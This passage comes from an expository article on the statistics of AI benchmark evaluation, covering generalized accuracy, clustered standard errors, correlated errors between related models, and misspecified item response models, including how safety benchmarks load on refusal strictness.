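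An interval that accounts for new problems is usually too wide for a claim about the fixed set. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score can't change in a rerun, yet the usual binomial formula gives the score on each problem a variance of 1/4.

More runs per problem narrow the interval for new problems only up to a point, because they don't reduce the error from sampling the problems. Ye simulated a benchmark of 1,000 problems and estimated a quantity closely related to the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. With 512 runs per problem, the median interval for those 1,000 problems was 0.032 wide. An analyst who knew every success probability exactly would still need an interval 0.057 wide for new problems.

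*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives the two targets separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

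The report estimates generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. Such a model expresses the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of fixed and random effects. A random effect is a draw from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. A simple example is the Rasch model with difficulties drawn from a normal distribution. The two accuracies are then

benchmark accuracy = average of σ(θ − b) over the benchmark's items

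generalized accuracy = average of σ(θ − b) over the whole distribution of difficulties.

Suppose item difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%. Because its chance on an average item is above one half, very hard items lower its average by more than very easy ones raise it.

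Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). When the mixed model was well specified, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution.

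NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question results divided by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrows them further. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

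Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid logical arguments. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between attempts on the logic task. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the first task and from repeated runs on the second.

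Generalized accuracy requires some idea of the population that the items represent, and most benchmarks aren't random samples from anything. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems at the time of collection, and they call treating these as a random draw an idealisation. The standard error for new items measures the error from drawing items at random, but not the bias that arises if next year's problems are of a different kind.

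### New subjects and task families

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how the choice of target changes a ranking of 15 models on MMLU. The data contained every model's answers under 100 prompt variants, which ask the same questions in different formats. Neuhof and Benjamini sampled 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and tested every pair of models with a paired t-test. They used these tests to build rank intervals, the ranges of leaderboard positions compatible with the data.

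The average gap between two models was the same in each analysis. Only the units changed, and with them the standard error:

| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question under one prompt | 570,000 | Every model has a clear rank |
| One prompt, averaged over all questions | 100 | Clear ranks again |
| One subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Rank intervals overlap |

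With subjects as units, for example, three models could each rank fourth. The smaller number of units doesn't explain the overlap, because the ranks stayed clear when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the prompts. The models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between prompts.

The clear ranks in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analysis counts every question 100 times, once per prompt, and treats closely related answers as independent. In the example with a variance of 0.30, this would reduce the standard error for the 57 subjects from 0.7 points to 0.07, so a lead of 0.2 points would appear significant. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this analysis supports conclusions only about the specific evaluation set and generally understates uncertainty.

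The comparison leaves out a useful intermediate case, in which each of the 5,700 questions is one unit, with its scores averaged over prompts. Without that case, we can't attribute the overlap in the last row to subjects alone, because some of it may come from variation between questions.

Some subjects hardly distinguish the models. By Neuhof and Benjamini's criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, were uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could rank in the top three in each. An average lead on MMLU can therefore come from a minority of subjects, so the gap in a single subject is more useful to a reader interested in that subject.

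It is debatable whether the 57 subjects are a sample from a larger population, since nobody drew them at random from a list of all subjects. A reader who only wants to know how the models compare on these 57 can leave the variation between subjects out of the error bar, but the error bar for a claim about general knowledge needs to include it.

A similar choice arises with METR's time horizons, a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR, a research non-profit, times people on software tasks and estimates the task length, in human time, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, which fall into 79 families of related tasks.

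Their main latent factor model is a version of the Rasch model in which the difficulty of a task is

b = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect.

The curve f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Both effects are random with mean zero, and their variances can change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian average over both effects to predict success on a new task from a new family. For a new task from a known family, an analyst would instead infer that family's effect from the data.

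Averaging over the effects gives the same 50% horizon as assuming that every task has the average difficulty for its length, because the effects are symmetric around zero, but it gives a shorter 80% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, a system would need log-odds of 1.4 to succeed on 80% of them. If difficulty varied enough to give the log-odds a standard deviation of 2, the system would need log-odds of about 2.2 on a task of average difficulty, which it reaches only on shorter tasks. The choice of target can therefore change the quantity being estimated as well as its error.

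Nguyen and Fithian use the 79 families, not the 228 tasks, as units for their main intervals. These intervals are for differences in prediction error between latent factor models, not for the horizons. They also hold out whole families when testing predictions, because the model is meant to be used on new families. If tasks in the same family behaved identically and all families were equally large, intervals based on 228 tasks would be about 40% too narrow. With families as units, most intervals for individual AI systems were too wide to show whether the new model predicted better than the baseline.

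### The target of a delta-method interval

With fixed item parameters, the delta-method variance of an ability gap is 1/I_A + 1/I_B. Taken literally, an interval based on this variance reflects how much the estimated gap would vary if each model answered the same items again and solved item j with probability P_j(θ).

But P_j(θ) is often not the model's actual chance of solving that item. Suppose a model has P = 0.7 on each of ten items with the same parameters, but always solves seven and always fails the other three. A rerun would produce the same marks, although the formula gives each mark a variance of 0.21. That variance would be correct for ten new items with the same parameters, if the model had a 70% chance of being able to solve each one.

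Real models often behave this way, as in the LeetCode runs. In METR's data, when one AI system attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% under a baseline that treats runs as independent. Part of the gap arises because the baseline predicts success only from how long a task takes humans and ignores other differences in difficulty.

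A delta-method interval with fixed item parameters is therefore usually too wide for a rerun of the same items. It is about right for new items with the same parameters from the same subjects, if the latent factor model holds and answers to different items are independent. For new subjects, it is too narrow whenever the ability gap varies between subjects, because the method gives each model a single ability, which assumes the same gap in every subject.

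Including the errors in the item parameters doesn't make the interval account for new subjects. Those errors shrink towards zero as the number of calibration models grows, but the variation between subjects remains. Treating the difficulties as random isn't enough either if the mixed model gives each item the same difficulty for every AI system. The mixed model also needs an effect that lets the gap between systems vary by subject.

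A simpler approach is to estimate the gap between A and B separately in each subject, on a common scale, and divide the standard deviation of these gaps by the square root of the number of subjects. A model with a perfect score in a subject has an infinite maximum likelihood ability there, but the analyst can still use the gaps in accuracy.

The accuracy gap also depends on the difficulty of the new items. Under the Rasch model, an ability gap of 0.6 produces an accuracy gap of about 15 percentage points on items that both models solve about half the time, but only about 3 points on items that they solve about 95% of the time. An interval for the accuracy gap that holds the item parameters fixed therefore applies only to new items with the same mix of difficulties.

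## What if the items, or the models, are not independent?

The standard error for new items of the same kind assumes local independence between items. It also assumes that two models' answers to the same item are unrelated, given their abilities and the item parameters. Real benchmarks violate both assumptions. Dependence between items usually makes the interval for the ability gap between two models too narrow, while dependence between the models usually makes it too wide. Closely related models in the calibration sample also provide less information about the items than the same number of unrelated models would.

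### Items that come in groups

Local independence fails when items share something that helps some models more than others, beyond what ability explains. Several questions may concern one passage, so a model that misreads it gets most of them wrong. Several problems may come from one template, with only the names and numbers changed. In a standard run, a language model answers each question separately, so one answer can't influence the next, but the shared content still makes its answers right or wrong together.

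Evaluators can also create dependence by counting repeated runs as new items, as in the pooled LeetCode intervals. On VerifyBench, a test of how well models judge answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same language model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Treating the ten ratings as independent made the standard error 2.8 times too small in the median case.

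To see the effect on a comparison, let d again be A's mark minus B's mark on an item, with variance v. Suppose the items form clusters of m, and any two differences in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The total of a cluster then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv each:

Var(cluster total) = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Under independence it would be mv. If different clusters are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of the whole gap grows by the same factor,

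1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective number of items.

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the multiplier is 2. An analyst who ignores the clusters understates the standard error by a factor of √2, and the coverage of a 95% interval falls to about 83%. If the 500 items in the comparison of 72% with 70% were 100 passages with five such questions each, they would be as informative as 250 independent items. The standard error of the ability gap would rise from 0.139 to 0.197, and its interval would widen from (−0.18, 0.37) to (−0.29, 0.48).

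Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance when clusters are large. With 100 items per cluster and ρ = 0.03, the variance is multiplied by almost 4. Adding questions to existing passages has limited benefit, because a cluster never provides more information than 1/ρ independent items, which is four when ρ is 0.25.

### From single scores to gaps

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that evaluators of language models use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 clusters.

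More recent measurements show that the correlation between items in a cluster depends heavily on the kind of cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of one template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 0.03 between tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each rule, and their correlation averages 0.90. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

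The table compares these results by applying each correlation to clusters of ten items. The correlations for Miller's three benchmarks are calculated from the reported ratios, assuming that all clusters within a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Correlation within a cluster | Standard error too small by, with ten items per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagnosticIQ | rule | 0.90 | a factor of 3.0 |
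| GSM-Symbolic (Qiu) | template | 0.74 | a factor of 2.8 |
| DROP (Miller) | passage | 0.54 | a factor of 2.4 |
| MGSM (Miller) | translated problem | 0.28 | a factor of 1.9 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | passage | 0.09 | a factor of 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qiu) | repository | 0.03 | a factor of 1.1 |

All these figures describe one model's score and can't simply be applied to the gap between two models. A passage that is hard for every model lowers both scores, so its effect cancels in the difference. Only a passage that suits A better than B contributes to ρ. *DiagnosticIQ*, for example, widens the 95% interval for a single score from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points and infers that three frontier models within one point of each other can't be separated. The wider interval doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because the interval includes variation in the difficulty of the rules, which all three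 models face.

An analysis can also remove too much. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analysed six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The paper's mixed model has an effect for each subject and each question, but these effects are the same for every AI model, so they cancel in the gap between two models. The standard error of the gap is 1.30 points, almost the same as the 1.28 points from a paired test that ignores subjects. This agreement doesn't show that clustering is harmless, because the mixed model doesn't let the gap vary by subject. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, allowed for clustering by subject in the paired comparison itself. This raised the number of neighbouring pairs in MMLU-Pro's top ten that fell short of the requirements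 for a test with a 5% error rate and 80% power from four to six, out of nine.

### Standard errors from clusters

Miller's formula for a gap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The analyst adds up the deviations of d from its average within each cluster, squares each total, and adds the squares:

SE² = (1/J²) Σ_clusters [Σ_items (d − average d)]²,

where J is the number of items. If the differences in a cluster tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and the standard error grows. For an ability gap, the equivalent is the sandwich covariance with whole passages, instead of single item columns, as clusters. Takayama and Shimizu warn that clustering doesn't resolve dependence between one cluster and another.

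The method needs many clusters. With only ten, the variance estimate is noisy, and the interval is too narrow whenever that estimate is low. If the clusters are equally large and their totals are normally distributed, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors has coverage of about 92% with ten clusters and 88% with five, even after the usual K/(K − 1) correction. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26 for ten clusters, or 2.78 for five, restores 95% coverage. These multipliers come from Student's t distribution and are no longer exact when clusters differ in size, as passages and repositories usually do.

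*GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum, and puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when the clusters are 11 to 20 language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated clustered benchmarks with small samples and found that neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals had the stated coverage.

Qiu shows that the ordinary interval can be too narrow when a small test draws on very few sources. Scores on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one,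 because a single repository provides no evidence of how much repositories differ.

In such cases the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from data outside the test. Qiu used sources such as the public results of ten earlier SWE-bench submissions, then widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the multiplier. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic tests with few templates, and to 94% or 95% on the SWE-bench tests. This works for a typical system, though the correlation differed considerably between submissions. To compare two models, the evaluator needs the correlation of the differences between earlier pairs of models.

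A cluster should be something that a new version of the benchmark would replace, such as a passage or template, and not a category that the design holds fixed. In MATH-500, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty level as a cluster and found a correlation of 0.40. The ordinary interval would have 58% coverage if each new version of the test contained only some of these combinations, but 99% if every version kept the same mix.

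Many benchmarks don't label their clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers them from embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success. It finds that treating every prompt as independent overstates the effective sample size. Its method can miss dependence between questions that look different but require the same trick.

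### Looking for dependence in the residuals

Another way to find dependent items is to look at the residuals, the part of each mark that the latent factor model leaves unexplained. Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, introduced in 1984, is the correlation between two items' residuals across test takers. If ability explains everything the items have in common, Q3 should be close to zero.

Q3 also estimates the ρ in the variance multiplier. If two models are unrelated and equally able, the covariance between their score differences on two items is twice the covariance between one model's residuals on those items. The variance of each difference also doubles, so the factor of two cancels and the correlation of the differences equals Q3.

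Test developers often flag pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 in absolute value. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found three such pairs with overlapping content in an astronomy test. Its analysts didn't think the questions were bad, so they merged each pair into one item with more than two possible scores. This kept the students' answers in the analysis without counting the overlapping content twice.

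A fixed threshold of 0.20 is unreliable for most AI data. With 60 models, the correlation between two unrelated residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so roughly one independent pair in eight exceeds the threshold by chance. With 14 models, as in the WebArena table, about half of independent pairs do. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead sets the threshold by simulating data that satisfy local independence, running the same analysis on them, and taking the 95th percentile of the absolute Q3 values. This threshold flags 5% of pairs when the items are independent.

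Li and colleagues had thousands of models, so chance correlations were small. On HellaSwag, Q3 averaged 0.004. After they subtracted this average, about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was 0.2%. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well at the benchmark level.

This conclusion is safer for short tests than for long ones. If 1% of the pairs in a bank of 1,000 items are correlated, the average item has ten correlated partners. If each of those correlations were 0.2 and all others were zero, the variance multiplier for the whole bank would be 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. In a random selection of 41 items from the bank, the average item would have only 0.4 correlated partners, and the multiplier would be 1.08. Negative correlations between other items would lower both multipliers, but a small share of dependent pairs doesn't show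 that a long test's standard error is accurate.

Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, shows how very small correlations add up. Across 70 language models and about 1,000 problems, the average residual correlation is roughly 0.0008. The multiplier is then 1 + 999 × 0.0008 = 1.8, so the problems are as informative as about 560 independent ones, and the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.34. Even an unlimited number of problems of this kind would be only as informative as about 1,250 independent ones.

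These numbers are only a rough guide. Other ways of estimating the correlation from the same data give 0.0013 and 0.0019, which would reduce the effective number of problems to about 430 or 350. The estimate also depends on how it is corrected for a bias. Fitting an ability forces a model's residuals to roughly balance out, which alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/(J − 1), where J is the number of problems. With 1,000 problems that is −0.001, about as large as the correlation being measured. A small pilot test would help little, since estimates from random sets of 200 problems averaged 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010.

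More elaborate latent factor models don't necessarily remove the dependence. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures, some with a separate ability for each benchmark. They used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had results from more than 4,000 models. Some pairs of items remained correlated under every structure, even the ones that fit best.

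### Related models in a comparison

Two models can fail on the same items because they share training data or a base model, or because one was trained on the other's outputs (distillation). Let ρ_AB be the correlation between the errors in A's and B's estimated abilities. If each error has variance v, the variance of the gap is 2v(1 − ρ_AB). An interval that assumes independence uses 2v and is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ_AB). For a correlation of 0.3, the interval is about 20% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval has 98% coverage. A gap with a correct z of 2.2 would then have a computed z of only 1.84, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. In the earlier example in which two models shared 320 successes, the correlation was 0.66.

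Several recent studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but their results can't all serve as ρ_AB. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, even with different makers and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

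These results are good evidence that models share causes of error. But every wrong option counts as 0 in an ability estimate, so the interval depends on how often both models are wrong. Two models could choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, and still fail together no more often than independent models would.

Raw error correlations have a different limitation, because they include the difficulty of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error, even if they work independently. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, although that range comes from earlier research.

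A latent factor model already accounts for item difficulty, so only the correlation left in the residuals can make its intervals too wide. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how accounting for difficulty changes this correlation in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using 72 AI models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. When they added item difficulties to a statistical model that had only abilities, the correlations between AI models shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

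Some dependence between closely related models remains after this adjustment. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted the 2PL and correlated the residuals of every pair of models. The two highest correlations among the 276 pairs were between two Phi models and between two Llama models.

The results of Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, allow a rough estimate of its size. They split the error in a model's leaderboard score into a part that all models share, a part that only its family shares, and a part of its own. The median correlation between scores was 0.71 within families and 0.50 between models from different providers. Removing the part that all models share leaves a within-family correlation of

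(0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

At that correlation, an interval comparing two models from the same family would be about 31% too wide if it assumed independence. The correlation depends on the family and on what we would sample again if we repeated the study. In one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, the score correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual items and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects.

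An analyst who has both models' answers to every item doesn't need these estimates, because the differences d already reflect the dependence. But if a leaderboard publishes only a separate standard error for each model, a reader has to assume a correlation or accept an interval that is probably too wide.

### Relatives in the calibration sample

When the related models are the ones that calibrate the items, dependence makes the item parameters less precise. The reasoning is the same as for passages, with families of models as the clusters. If N models form families of m, and the residuals of two relatives on an item have correlation ρ, the effective number of models is

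N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Sixty models in families of six with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 60/3.5, or about 17, independent models. With the correlation of 0.42 estimated from the leaderboard data, the equivalent would be about 19 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

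Adding more fine-tunes of the same base models does little to improve a calibration. Ten families with a correlation of 0.5 within each family can never give more information than 20 independent models, however many models each contains. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a few base models, and that counting them as independent overstates precision. For example, 4,000 models in 40 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.42, would give about as much information as 94 independent models.

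The loss matters most for 2PL discriminations. In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0, their errors increased the variance of the gap by a proportion of about 6.9/N. With 60 independent calibration models, the standard error therefore needs to be 6% larger than it would be if the items were known. If the effective number of models is 17, it needs to be 18% larger, and an analyst who adds only 6% gets intervals with about 92% coverage. This calculation assumes that related models have similar abilities, so that their shared errors push a discrimination estimate in the same direction.

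A large family in the calibration sample can also bias the comparison in favour of its own relatives. If a strong family does unusually well on an item, the item appears more discriminating than it is and gets a higher weight. A new model from that family is likely to do well on the same item and benefit from the extra weight. Suppose 6 of the 60 calibration models are relatives of A, none are relatives of B, and A, B and these six all have ability 1. Each relative's residual contributes to the error in an item's estimated discrimination with a weight of 1/(0.144 × 60). If A's residual has a correlation of 0.5 with each relative's, its covariance with that error is 6 × 0.5/(0.144 × 60), or 0.35, times P(1 − P). Summing this over the items and dividing by the information gives A a spurious lead of about 0.35.

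The figure is a tangent approximation, which is rough with so few models, but adding items doesn't reduce the bias. If a family's ability is below the items' difficulty, the bias has the opposite sign, and the estimated abilities of related models are too low.

Shared errors in the calibration sample are also hard to detect. When Jo and colleagues fitted a latent factor model to OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated. As they added models from other developers, correlations between the OpenAI models appeared. In the narrow sample, an item that the whole family failed simply looked difficult. Small residual correlations in a sample of closely related models therefore don't show that the models are independent.

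To account for dependence within model families, the analyst can compute the item parameters' standard errors with a sandwich covariance that treats each family, instead of each model, as a cluster. This is better than keeping one model per family, which would leave 10 models in the example, where all 60 together carry as much information as 17 independent ones. But ten families provide only ten clusters, too few for a reliable variance estimate. Testing models from additional families improves both the calibration and the estimate of its error.

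## What if the latent factor model is wrong?

No benchmark's answers follow the Rasch model or the 2PL exactly. A single ability can't describe an AI model that is strong in one subject and weak in another, multiple-choice formats let weak models guess, and some answer keys are wrong. The software still produces an ability estimate and a standard error, and the standard error can be very small. The interval may then be centred on a different quantity from the one the reader wants.

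### The target of a misspecified fit

Let g(y) be the true probability of a set of answers y, and let f(y; θ) be the probability that the latent factor model assigns to it. The Kullback–Leibler distance between the two is

distance(θ) = E[log g(y)] − E[log f(y; θ)],

where E is the average over answers drawn from g. Only the second term depends on θ. Maximum likelihood makes the sample version of that term as large as possible, so with more and more data the estimate approaches the value θ* that minimises the distance. Halbert White set out this theory in 1982, extending work by Peter Huber from 1967. Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true value. As *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) explains, it picks out the member of the wrong family that is closest to the process that generated the data. For a Rasch ability with known difficulties, it is the ability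 at which the predicted number of right answers equals the model's real expected number.

Let δ be the gap that the reader wants to know and δ* the gap between the two models' pseudo-true abilities. The error then has two parts:

δ̂ − δ = (δ̂ − δ*) + (δ* − δ).

The first part is chance error. It shrinks as items are added, and a sandwich covariance can still estimate its variance. The second part stays the same no matter how many items are added, and the sandwich covariance gives no information about it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this as the difference between variance robustness and target robustness.

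Adding items therefore lowers coverage. If δ* is one standard error away from δ, a 95% interval contains δ 83% of the time. With four times as many items, the same distance is two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%. With sixteen times as many, it falls to 2%.

The sandwich covariance is unreliable with few clusters, and *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that it can also be inefficient when the fitted model is right. According to *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014), a 2006 critique accepted the mathematics of Huber and White but opposed the practical use of models known to be wrong. For benchmarks, this objection has force only if δ* has no useful interpretation.

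### One scale for two abilities

Suppose model A has an ability of 1 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and model B has the reverse. Every item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Each model then solves 73.1% of the items in its stronger subject and 50% in the other. An analyst gives both models 10,000 items and fits the Rasch model with a single ability:

| Mathematics items | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Estimated ability gap | 95% interval | z |
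|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.9% | 59.2% | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 59.2% | 63.9% | −0.20 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −6.7 |

A leads by 4.6 points, with z about 7, when 60% of the items are mathematics, and B leads by the same amount when 40% are. Both intervals are narrow, but the item mix alone determines which model leads. Even with 53% mathematics items, the interval for A's lead would exclude zero. With 100,000 items, z would rise to 21. A sandwich covariance clustered by item widens the intervals by only 3%.

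Each of these intervals is valid for its own mix. A reader whose work is 60% mathematics and 40% coding, at this difficulty, should expect more correct answers from A. But this doesn't make A more capable in general, because the real gaps are +1 in one subject and −1 in the other. Econometricians have the same problem with pseudo-true values. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026), the pseudo-true value depends on how the analysis weights different pieces of evidence, and a benchmark's item mix is one such weighting.

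The 2PL adds a second weighting, by item discrimination, so the result can depend on which older models the analyst happened to use for calibration. If those models differ a lot in mathematics but little in coding, the mathematics items will have higher discriminations. When these discriminations are more than 1.5 times those of the coding items, A leads even on the benchmark with 40% mathematics.

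### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Such conflicts exist in practice. To examine how many abilities their eight safety benchmarks measure, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the estimated abilities of 134 AI models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

They named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

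- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and at the opposite end OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm: AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).

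The evidence against a single ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One common fit index and one version of a test against random data favoured three factors, while another version of the test favoured two. Fitting the individual items directly didn't settle the choice between two and three either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

A single ability fitted to all the items mostly measured refusal strictness. The average loadings, which serve as discriminations, were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Because the OR-Bench-Hard loading is negative, refusing harmless requests makes a model look safer on this scale.

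Accuracy has the same problem. OR-Bench-Hard supplies 1,318 of the 5,067 items, so it has 26% of the weight if an evaluator pools all items and 12.5% if the evaluator averages the eight benchmark scores. That choice alone could change whether a strict model ranks above a permissive one.

A single benchmark can also measure more than one ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models on 398 HarmBench items of three types: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each latent factor model predicted them, using log-loss, the average of −log(probability assigned to the hidden answer), where lower is better. The log-loss was 0.258 with a separate ability for each item type and 0.322 for the best latent factor model with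 one ability. The ability for direct requests had a correlation of 0.79 with the ability for contextual requests, but only 0.45 with the ability for copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. When they removed these items, two abilities still predicted the answers slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

### Floors and ceilings

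The Rasch model and the 2PL assume that a weak enough model always fails and a strong enough one always succeeds. Larger latent factor models relax this with a floor c and a ceiling d:

P(right) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

With d fixed at 1, this is the three-parameter model (3PL). With both free, it is the four-parameter model (4PL).

Suppose guessing on four-option questions gives every item a minimum success probability of 0.25. An analyst fits the Rasch model, which assumes no such floor, to items of difficulty 0. Two AI models with abilities of −2 and −1 score about 34% and 45%, and the estimated gap in ability is 0.47 instead of 1. For abilities of 2 and 3, the estimated gap is 0.98. The floor therefore compresses the scale mainly at low abilities.

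A ceiling on scores below 100% shrinks the estimated ability gaps between the strongest models. For example, if a faulty grader rejects 5% of right answers at random, two models with abilities of 3 and 5 score 90.5% and 94.4%, and the estimated gap between them is 0.56 instead of 2. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.91. With 10,000 items, it narrows to between 0.46 and 0.67, but the estimate is no closer to 2.

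A floor or ceiling that is the same for two models answering the same items changes the size of the gap between them but not their order. The order can change if only one model guesses. For example, a model of ability 1 that leaves questions blank instead of guessing scores 73.1% on these items, while a model of ability 0.6 that guesses scores 73.4%.

The evidence that AI benchmarks need these extra parameters is mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 2PL with larger versions using AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. Adding a floor (the 3PL) improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient grader passes some unsafe answers. Adding a ceiling as well (the 4PL) never improved it. On several benchmarks the 4PL had a lower likelihood than the 3PL, which is impossible if the software has found the best solution.

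An estimated floor can also compensate for another fault in the model. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that the 3PL was the best latent factor model with one ability, but with three abilities, adding floors no longer improved the log-loss (0.261 against 0.258).

### Wrong keys and memorised answers

A wrong answer key on a two-option item reverses every model's mark on that item. If model A is right 90% of the time and model B 85%, wrong keys on 5% of the items shrink A's lead from 5 points to 4.5, and wrong keys on 30% shrink it to 2. A few wrong keys therefore have little effect on most comparisons, but they are harmful when comparing the best models, which make few other errors that could distinguish them.

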